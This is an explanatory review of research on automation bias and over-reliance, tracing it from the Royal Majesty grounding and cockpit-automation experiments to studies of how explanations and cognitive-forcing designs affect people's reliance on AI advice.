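# Automation bias and over-reliance on AI assistants, from aviation research to language models

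## Aviation origins and the 1997 account of misuse and disuse

Automation bias is relying on an automated aid's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. It is one of several problems that arise when people share a task with a machine that is usually right. Over time they check the machine less, and then they miss its failures or act on its mistakes. Psychologists studying airline cockpits named and measured these problems from the 1980s on. Researchers studying how people use AI advice took them up again around 2021, and the same questions now apply to assistants built on language models. The opposite problem, in which people ignore or switch off machines that would have helped them, is just as old.

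### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

One of the best-documented cases is the grounding of a cruise ship, described in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship left Bermuda for Boston around noon on June 9, 1995. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came apart at the connector. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. This estimate does not correct for wind or current, and an east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship steadily off its track. At 22:25 on June 10, it ran onto a shoal about ten nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. None of the 1,509 people aboard was injured. Repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

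When the receiver switched to dead reckoning, it chirped for one second, and the small letters "SOL" and "DR" stayed on its screen in the chart room, behind the bridge console. The installer had not connected a louder external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. As a remaining safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was dead reckoning too, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed however far the ship drifted and the alarm did not sound.

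The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so plotting them could not reveal a GPS error. A second receiver on board used Loran-C, a land-based radio system, and it showed the true position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers that afternoon and found their positions about a mile apart, but the board concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks. That evening the chief officer took a radar target to be the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, because it appeared when and where he expected it. Glare kept him from seeing it, and it was probably a different buoy well to the west. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the master he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights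 to port and later blue and white water dead ahead, but he did nothing. The depth alarm was still set to zero, as it was in harbour. At the usual setting of three metres, it might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge. It also lists the company's failure to train them, deficiencies in the design of the system and its operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues he had. *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, an article in the trade magazine Professional Mariner, objects that the board focused on automation and almost ignored basic seamanship. The objection has some merit, since an officer who knew nothing about GPS modes could have saved the ship by checking the depth or identifying a buoy. But the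 board did criticize the officers' seamanship at length, and the two explanations are compatible, because it suggested that after three and a half years of reliable GPS the officers may have thought a second source of position unnecessary.

On earlier voyages, GPS trouble had usually set off the loud position alarm. The officers had also come to wait for that alarm, a backup, and stopped checking the letters on the receiver, which were the primary indicator. The board called this "primary/backup inversion", a term from a 1980 paper by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry on flight-deck automation. The board had seen the same pattern in a 1987 airliner crash near Detroit, where the crew attempted to take off in the wrong configuration and had apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the flaps and slats themselves.

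Two terms common in later research describe the errors on this voyage well. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not signal it, as all the officers did when no alarm followed the loss of satellite data. A commission error is following wrong advice from the aid without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. The second officer made one when he kept to the track on the display after the lookouts had reported lights that should not have been there.

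### Complacency as an explanation

Aviation already called this kind of lapse complacency. In 1976 NASA began publishing reports from its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of incidents from the people involved. The first report, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976), is the source of a much-repeated definition of complacency. It describes complacency, roughly, as a self-satisfaction that may make crews less vigilant because they assume, without good reason, that the system is in a satisfactory state.

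The word "complacency" is easy to apply after the event, and people use it broadly. A bulletin from NASA ASRS, the same reporting system, includes a pilot of a small Cessna who lost engine power and landed off the airfield. He blamed complacency because he had overlooked part of a checklist, though no automated aid had misled him.

Wiener used the title of a 1981 talk to a Flight Safety Foundation seminar to question whether the term "complacency" was useful for air safety. In a passage from the talk, reproduced in *Complacency* by the consultancy Aerossurance, experience, training and knowledge contribute to complacency, which makes crews hurry through checklists, monitor their instruments poorly and take shortcuts. An investigator who finds a hurried checklist can infer complacency from it and then offer complacency as the cause. Experiments can avoid this circular reasoning by showing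 under what conditions people check less, and how much less. Critics still object that the term gives an illusion of understanding because nobody has broken it down into smaller parts, according to *Complacency*, a page on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary.

Laboratory work from 1993 onward defined automation complacency more narrowly and in a way that was easier to test. In this sense, complacency means checking an automated system less than one should, and therefore noticing its failures late or missing them. The definition still needs a standard for how much checking is enough, since nobody can check everything all the time.

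*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave a reason to expect poor checking even from conscientious people. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The remaining work is largely watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to detect faults, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people "can write down numbers without noticing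 what they are". The officers of the Royal Majesty did much the same when they copied hourly coordinates from a screen that also displayed "DR".

Bainbridge also pointed out that engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. She called this an impossible task. Her argument applies fully only where the operator has no independent way to check the answer. On the Royal Majesty, anyone could have checked the ship's position against the Loran-C, the buoys and the depth of water, but checking was dull and had seemed pointless for years. Bainbridge noted too that skills decay without practice, so the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

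### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) brought excessive and insufficient reliance on automation together in one account, *Humans and Automation*. Raja Parasuraman was a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, and Victor Riley worked at Honeywell, which makes aircraft systems. They defined automation as a machine performing a function that a person used to perform, and they sorted what people do with it into four categories.

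Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off, as when a pilot engages the autopilot for the cruise. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as the Royal Majesty's officers did, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless management was present. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers.

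Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever is left over. In one of Parasuraman and Riley's examples, an aircraft sensor detects whether weight is resting on the wheels and locks out some of the pilot's actions when it is not. The lockout prevents a pilot's error in the air, but if the sensor fails on the ground, it blocks correct actions, so the possibility of human error has moved from the pilot to the designer. In another example, a transit system's managers refused to let train operators use manual control in bad weather, and this policy contributed to a collision.

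It proved hard to predict when a person would use automation. Trust has a strong influence. Parasuraman and Riley found that operators tend to rely on automation when they trust it more than their own manual skill, and that they may keep relying on it through failures. The effect of workload is less certain. Operators cite it as a reason to automate, but experimenters who made tasks harder often saw no change in use. Perceived risk also affects use, as does the effort of deciding whether to engage an aid, which can deter people from using one that would have helped. Two studies found no relation between people's attitudes to automation and their reliance on it. All these factors interact, and individuals differ widely.

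How well people monitor running automation depends on how busy they are with other tasks, how reliable and consistent the automation has been, and how visible its current state is. Monitoring is poorest when reliability is constant, which is what engineers try to achieve. Engineers have more control over visibility. Parasuraman and Riley recommended prominent indicators of the system's state, more feedback for automation with more authority, and brief returns to manual control, after which people monitor better.

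Abuse can also lead to misuse and disuse. A designer who reduces the operator to a monitor and hides the system's state creates the conditions for misuse. The Royal Majesty's officers relied too much on the automation, but other people had put the receiver out of sight, left its external alarm unconnected and bought no formal training in the bridge system. Disuse often begins with where the designer sets an alarm's threshold.

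### Why people ignore good alarms

An alarm must be sensitive to catch almost every fault, but a sensitive alarm often sounds when nothing is wrong. How much this matters depends on the base rate, which is how often the fault is present. Suppose, for illustration, that an alarm sounds for 99% of faults and in 5% of checks where there is no fault. The table shows the results of 100,000 checks at two base rates.

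| Fault present in | Faults | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of checks | 100 | 99 | 4,995 | about 2% |
| 10% of checks | 10,000 | 9,900 | 4,500 | about 69% |

In general, if *p* is the base rate, *h* the share of faults that trigger the alarm and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Both rows describe the same device. Where faults are rare, operators get about fifty false alarms for every real one, and they learn to respond slowly, ignore the alarm or disconnect it. For half the alarms to be true at the lower base rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% without the alarm missing more faults. Raising the alarm's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more faults.

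Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to designers who had set this trade-off without considering the base rate. They also saw promise in alarms that show degrees of danger instead of only sounding or staying silent. A later experimental paper, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cites a supporting 1985 result by Robert Sorkin and David Woods that a person with an alarm may outperform the person alone only when the false alarm rate is relatively low.

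Operators can still be wrong to ignore an alarm that is true only 2% of the time. A ten-second check is well worth making when a missed fault can bring down an aircraft, though it may not be if checking means halting a production line. The calculation explains why people stop responding, and whoever chose the threshold bears a good part of the responsibility.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

The field usually states its goal as Lee and See did, that a person's trust should match what the system can do. They called this match calibration. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of them leads to disuse, so a designer who only tries to raise trust may do harm. The right level of trust can also change suddenly, as it did on the Royal Majesty. The GPS's record over the previous three years justified high trust, but the receiver changed mode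 within an hour of leaving port, and the officers kept trusting it as much as before.

Research on AI advice mostly measures behaviour rather than trust. Over-reliance is measured as the share of wrong advice that a person follows, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that a person overrides. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Two people can have the same overall accuracy but different levels of over-reliance. In an invented case, an aid gives 100 yes-or-no answers, 80 of them right. Someone who follows 12 of the 20 wrong answers and overrides 8 of the 80 right ones is correct 80 times, with an over-reliance of 60% and an under-reliance of 10%. Someone who accepts every answer unread is also correct 80 times, but has an over-reliance of 100%.

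Over-reliance in this sense, following wrong advice, is narrower than the 1997 definition of misuse. An officer who never checks the Loran-C on a voyage when the GPS works follows no wrong advice, so a count of over-reliance misses him, even though he checks no more than the crew that ran aground did. An experimenter can detect his behavior only by making the aid fail.

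## Laboratory experiments on complacency and automation bias, 1993 to 2010

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In two experiments, 40 people worked at a desktop flight simulation in 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving target centred and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine instruments for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. Its reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

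People whose automated routine had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose routine varied in reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The constant condition included people whose routine was consistently poor, so a predictable record may be enough to stop people checking, even when it isn't a good one.

The experimenters also had people monitor the engine as their only task. These people caught nearly every failure, and it no longer mattered whether the routine's reliability was constant or varied.

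### Where the attention goes

The best explanation for that last result is that the other tasks competed for people's attention. If the instruments had been hard to read, people would have missed failures in the single-task condition too. If the problem had been boredom from watching, which was Bainbridge's worry, removing the other tasks should have made things worse. Operators who neglect a target immediately see it drift off centre, but neglecting an automated gauge has no visible effect until the automation fails. When they are busy, people therefore shift their attention towards the manual tasks. They seem to shift more of it when the automation performs consistently, because changes in its performance give them a reason to check it.

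A laboratory routine that fails many times in half an hour is far less reliable than anything on an airliner. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Parasuraman therefore made the automation fail only once. Many participants with other tasks to do missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. One failure gives only one yes-or-no result per person, so the estimates are coarse, but it is much closer to what the Royal Majesty's officers faced, because their GPS had worked well for years.

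These experiments counted detections, so researchers inferred the shift of attention from what people missed. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, later recorded the eye movements of experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a planned scheme in which pilots would share decisions with controllers. An aid warned of conflicts between aircraft. Controllers did better and had a lower mental workload when the aid was reliable, but when it was imperfect they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than controllers working manually. The controllers who missed the conflict had also looked at the radar display less often, as Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) point out in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field. This is a correlation within a small group of specialists, but the study measured checking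 directly and linked less frequent checking to missing the conflict.

### An aid that gives instructions

An engine monitor works in the background, but other aids recommend actions, which makes commission errors possible as well as omission errors. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied both kinds of error with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka compared students who had an aid that recommended actions with students who did not.

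The 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on the map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which action to take. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive for another six, so it was about 94% reliable in both functions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

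Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not report, while unaided students missed an average of 0.18. Any response, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the event. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the accurate gauges were on the same screen. Only one aided student followed none of the wrong directives, and almost a quarter followed all six.

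Yet the aided students scored higher overall. The table divides the 100 events by what the aid did. The figures for the two groups of faulty events are calculated from the average errors and the totals.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct, with aid | Correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the event correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Did not report it | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
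| Total | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events than people without it, and about 6 fewer on the faulty ones. At those rates, the aid would have stopped improving total scores once roughly one event in five was faulty, assuming that people kept treating it the same way. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick state in the journal version of the study, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), that people without the aid outperformed those with it. That group did better on the events the aid missed but scored lower overall, and anyone deciding whether to install such an aid needs both results.

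The aided students scored almost exactly 88, the total they would have reached by always following the aid. But they caught more than half of the events the aid failed to report and rejected about a third of its wrong directives, while making errors on about five of the events where it was right.

On average, participants estimated that the aid was about 81% reliable, both for announcing events and for giving correct directives, when its true reliability was 94%. They underestimated the aid but still followed it against gauges they knew to be accurate, so excess trust cannot be the only reason for their errors.

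Trust may still explain some of the differences between individuals. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds. (The text of Skitka's report states the reverse, but its table of correlations is clear.) However, students answered the questionnaire after the flights, so their errors could have affected their opinions. A student who checked the gauges would catch more of the aid's mistakes and therefore rate it lower. The strongest correlation, 0.66, was between following wrong directives and agreeing that the aid had let one "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Students also gave this opinion after the flights, but it fits the idea that they had handed a job over to the aid, whatever they thought of it.

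The tracking results fit the attention account less well. If the aid had freed attention for the manual task, aided students should have tracked the target better, but their tracking was not significantly better. They also found the work just as difficult and reported trying just as hard. They clearly gave the gauges less attention than the unaided students did, but the experiment does not show what they attended to instead.

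### Pilots, partners and training

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays have replaced most of the dials, instead of students with ten minutes' practice. The pilots made both omission and commission errors in simulated flights that contained opportunities for each. The experimenters also made some pilots accountable, meaning that they would have to justify their performance, but this made no significant difference.

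Pilots who reported feeling accountable made fewer errors and were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues. Mosier and colleagues found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and the feeling may not have caused the checking, since a careful pilot may both check more and feel more responsible. The finding is also hard for an airline to apply, because it cannot easily make pilots feel accountable, even though it can hold them accountable.

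The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. This is a problem for accident investigators, who rely on crews to tell them what they saw. It is also a problem for the pilots, because someone who believes he saw confirming evidence has no reason to think he failed to look for it.

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, tested whether working in pairs also helps people who use an automated aid. According to Skitka's report, 144 students flew four flights, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. The aid again failed to report six events and gave six wrong directives. In each pair, one student did the tracking and pressed the buttons, while the other helped to monitor and worked through multiplication problems that stood in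 for a co-pilot's other duties.

Pairs made as many errors of each kind as people working alone. There are at least two possible reasons. One is social loafing, in which people in groups often put in less effort than they would alone. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a detection task as individuals did. Another possible reason is that the co-pilots also had sums to do. If competing work draws attention away from the automation, a second busy person would be distracted too. The study cannot separate these explanations, and it does not rule out that a partner who only had to watch would help.

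The crews also received one of three kinds of training. The experimenters told some crews that they could verify the aid's directives, and others that they must. They told the remaining crews about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, and instructed these crews to verify every directive. Crews with this last training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for crews told that they must verify and 3.84 for crews told only that they could. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside each directive, which had no effect.

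Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A likely reason is that a directive shows people when and where to check, but they get no such signal when the aid fails to report an event. To catch the event, they have to keep scanning all the instruments for the whole flight, which is the work the aid was supposed to take over. Training people to keep scanning when the aid already appears to be doing it is much harder than training them to check a gauge before pressing a button.

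The trained crews did make fewer commission errors. But the experimenters counted errors on the faulty events, and these counts cannot show whether the crews also began to reject correct directives. If they did, the training replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance.

### The attention-based model

For most of this period researchers treated complacency as a problem for people who monitor automated systems and automation bias as a separate problem for people who take advice from them. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

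In their model, features of the automation, the situation and the person together determine how much attention the person gives to the underlying information, such as the gauges or the radar picture, rather than to the aid's output. The features of the automation include how reliable and consistent it is. The situation matters chiefly through the number of competing tasks, and the personal factors include attitudes to technology and current state of mind. Someone who pays less attention to the underlying information may look at it less often, or may look at it without taking in what it shows.

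While the aid is right, skipping a check has no bad consequences, so the person becomes more willing to skip the next one. When the aid eventually fails, the same lack of attention produces an omission error if the aid reported nothing, or a commission error if it gave wrong advice. Noticing a failure temporarily makes the person more likely to check.

This feedback loop fits the Royal Majesty well, because each uneventful voyage made the second receiver seem less necessary to the officers. It also explains why expertise does not protect people, since experts have usually had more uneventful voyages than beginners. It can also account for people who look at a gauge and still follow an aid that contradicts it, which a theory based only on where people look could not.

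The model predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. It has no formula for how much checking will fall if an aid's reliability rises from 90% to 99%, and Parasuraman and Manzey offer it as a guide for further research. Their review's conclusion that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias goes further than the evidence above. Neither eliminated the bias, but in the crew study, training about the errors themselves cut commission errors by about a third.

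### Whether complacency explains anything

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker and Hollnagel made a more basic objection in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), arguing that complacency is a folk concept. People define it with equally vague words, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, which makes claims about it very hard to disprove.

This objection fairly describes how many accident reports use the word "complacency", but it is less fair to the experiments. The 1993 study found that people miss more failures when automation is consistent and they have other work to do, a claim the data could have contradicted. Part of the objection still holds, because a count of missed failures cannot also explain why people missed them. Researchers need to measure checking separately from detection, so the controllers' eye movements are more valuable than another count of misses.

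Another option is to define complacency more narrowly. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (de Winter, 2014) discusses the same dispute over situation awareness and workload, and de Winter suggests that such concepts are defined largely by the procedures used to measure them. Complacency would then mean a low rate of checking, without implying anything about self-satisfaction. This definition would drop most of what people mean when they use the word to assign blame, though that may not matter much.

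Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention among instruments, accepted that checking can be measured and asked how often operators should check, since checking takes time from other tasks. If *p* is the chance that the aid has failed since the last look, *H* the harm that a look would then prevent and *c* the harm done by taking time from other tasks, a look is worthwhile only when *pH* is greater than *c*. If *H* is 50 times *c*, looking is worthwhile once *p* passes 2%. With an aid that fails every 200 minutes on average, *p* reaches 2% about four minutes after a look, and with one that fails every 1,000 minutes it takes about 20. Someone who follows this rule perfectly will still miss a brief failure that falls between two looks, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. Moray concluded that people are complacent only if they check less often than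 the optimal rate, and that researchers have to work out this rate before they use the word.

His argument is strong against the early experiments, which compared groups with one another but not with an optimum. The group that detected 82% of failures may have been checking more than was worthwhile, so the other group's 33% does not by itself show that it checked too little. The argument is weaker against commission errors. Skitka's students were given directives that identified the gauge at issue, about one directive in sixteen was wrong, and checking took only a glance at another part of the same screen. It is hard to find values of *H* and *c* that would make it sensible to follow four wrong directives out of six, unless the students did not care about the outcome. Some may not have, since they were taking part for course credit.

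Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, took up Moray's challenge and calculated the best checking strategy for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. In their model, this strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, so high reliability did not justify checking less. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, the monitoring of people with constant, highly reliable automation was further from the optimum than that of the other participants.

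But these people's monitoring became more efficient over time. Complacency should get worse as the automation builds up a good record, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that it did not account for the poor monitoring. Their result is also hard to reconcile with Parasuraman and Manzey's view that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The result depends on one model and its assigned costs, and different costs could change the optimum. Even so, some of what the early experiments recorded as complacency could have been people still learning how often to look.

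## Explanations and cognitive forcing: tests of two remedies since 2021

The crews in Skitka's studies kept following a machine's mistakes even after training and instructions, so later researchers tried changing the advice itself. Some hoped people would catch an AI's errors if it gave its reasons. A doctor might reject one diagnosis after seeing that the program had based it on a scratch on the X-ray film, then accept the next because it was based on a visible fracture. Used this way, explanations would reduce over-reliance without causing under-reliance.

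Early experiments seemed to confirm the hope, because people who saw an AI's explanations decided more accurately than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in nearly all of these experiments the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping. In one, people classifying hotel reviews as genuine or fake were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with the AI's help, but the AI alone was 87% accurate. Anything that persuaded people to agree with that AI would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood its reasons.

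Bansal and colleagues therefore set a harder test, complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together must be more accurate than either alone. The pair can beat the AI alone only if the person corrects more of the AI's wrong answers than they overturn of its right ones.

### Explanations that persuade

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 for each version of each task. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 questions like those on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. For the reviews, they paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

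Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer, and for the law questions it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, which is complementary performance, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. In the other two tasks, people and the AI together also beat either alone, and adding explanations again did not significantly improve accuracy.

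The totals combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people agree with it more whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by about 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were obvious to most people. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so a few obvious errors could have taught them to be wary. One participant reported no longer taking the AI's advice after two wrong answers.

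The researchers also presented the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with its doubtful recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because a person who doubts the AI still has to work out the right answer. Explanations by a human expert did no better than the AI's own, which is evidence against the idea that the highlights were just too crude.

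Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. In the comments the researchers sampled, 17 people mentioned doing so, while 29 mentioned using them to read faster. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, similarly found that explanations shortened the work in a game and a simulated radiology task, but did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it.

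The AI was a version of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and it answered only 65% of the law questions correctly. No program at the time could write usable explanations for those questions, so one of the researchers wrote them. Current language models answer such questions far better and can argue fluently for any of the options. The accuracy figures are therefore out of date, but people's tendency to agree with the AI may still hold, since well-written arguments for wrong answers misled them on the law questions.

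### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people seldom study each explanation but form a general opinion of the AI, and that the mere presence of explanations makes it seem competent. They borrowed a remedy from medicine, where clinicians use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgements. They used the term "cognitive forcing function" for a design feature that makes people think about a decision before they can accept the AI's answer.

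The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and recommended replacing one that contained few.

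Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion at once, with figures for how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. The three forcing designs delayed the suggestion. In one, people had to answer first and could then revise; in another, they had to wait 30 seconds; in the third, they had to click a button to ask for it. The table shows which ingredient people picked when the AI was wrong. It combines the three forcing designs because their results did not differ significantly.

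| Ingredient picked | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong one | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong one | – | 27% | 26% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on this choice from 64% to 48%, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. On the full decision, which included the replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

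Forcing also did not raise accuracy over all the questions. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with plain explanations, both well below the AI's 75%. Forcing helped on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, but the averages imply that it lowered accuracy on the rest, to about 67%, compared with about 72% for plain explanations. Forcing probably replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance. Skitka's error counts had not ruled out the same effect for training.

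Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. The direct comparison only partly supports this. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale) but did not trust or like them significantly less. The better evidence is a correlation in which people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong.

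The researchers also divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking. With forcing, the half who enjoyed it more improved from 2% to 11% on the full decision when the AI was wrong, while the other half did not improve significantly. The two halves differed much less in picking the ingredient, where the first improved from 8% to 29% and the second from 9% to 26%. Enjoying hard thinking did not protect people by itself, since with plain explanations those who enjoyed it more followed 77% of the AI's wrong choices of ingredient, compared with 50% for the others, who made more mistakes of their own.

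The participants were online workers paid a small fee to swap ingredients, and professionals may respond differently to a delay in their own work. A 2026 trial has since tested nudges on physicians.

### When checking is cheap

Plain explanations may also have failed in earlier experiments because they saved people no work, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. To check an AI's argument about a passage of text, a person has to read the passage, which is most of the original task. People weigh the effort of checking against the value of a right answer, and when checking is as hard as doing the task, many accept the AI's answer without checking. This is close to Moray's rule that a look is worthwhile only when *pH* is greater than *c*, the effort of looking. A useful explanation lowers *c* by making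 the answer easier to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI chose an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, which went through a wall when the choice was wrong. In the first study, highlighting made no detectable difference to over-reliance on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it on mazes of 50 by 50, where checking whether the path hits a wall is much faster than solving the maze.

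In the later studies, over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when a right answer earned more money. Both results are hard to explain if over-reliance is a fixed habit. The theory predicts less well how much harder a task must be before explanations help, since Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted a benefit on the medium mazes too but did not find one.

Mazes are also an unusually favorable test case for explanations, because a wrong path always crosses a wall, which anyone can recognize. A written argument for the wrong answer to a law question may contain no such obvious error, or only one that a person who already knows the answer would notice. The studies show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but designers still have to find explanations for ordinary work that make errors as easy to see as they are in a maze.

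### What Microsoft's reviews recommended

Microsoft, which sells AI assistants to businesses, has collected much of this research for its product teams. In *Overreliance on AI*, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022) reviewed about 60 papers. They attributed over-reliance to people underestimating their own performance or overestimating the system's, and measured it by whether people accept incorrect output. They recommended warning new users that over-reliance is common and prompting people to reflect on their own thinking. They also recommended that teams keep measuring over-reliance after release, because trust in an AI changes over time. In a later talk, *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, Vorvoreanu warned that many such remedies can increase over-reliance.

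Two years after the first review, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu reviewed about 50 papers on generative AI in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* and criticized the usual measure of reliance. Experiments generally treat each answer as wholly right or wholly wrong, but a generated report can be partly right, and sometimes nobody knows the right answer. Following Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, they preferred to judge whether a person relies on the AI where it can be expected to do better. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, an unsure person should accept its answer, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong, though a count of over-reliance would record that acceptance as an error.

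This approach fits Moray's view of complacency, which also judges the policy rather than a single miss. But the approach works only if someone knows how accurate the AI is on the task at hand. An overall accuracy figure is of little use for an assistant that does tasks as different as drafting contracts and planning trips.

Passi and colleagues also gave more weight to the effort of checking. Generative AI produces a lot of text quickly, and people take its fluency as a sign of accuracy. The most promising explanations therefore helped people verify an answer rather than showing how the model had reached it. In one experiment they cite, AI-written critiques helped people find 50% more mistakes in summaries. In another, background information from outside the model reduced agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%, but it also made people more confident in their own judgement when the background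 was wrong.

Whether such help works can depend on small differences in design. Highlighting the words a model had been least likely to produce helped people catch errors when researching cars, but it did not help programmers with generated code. Programmers did benefit from highlights on the code they would probably need to edit.

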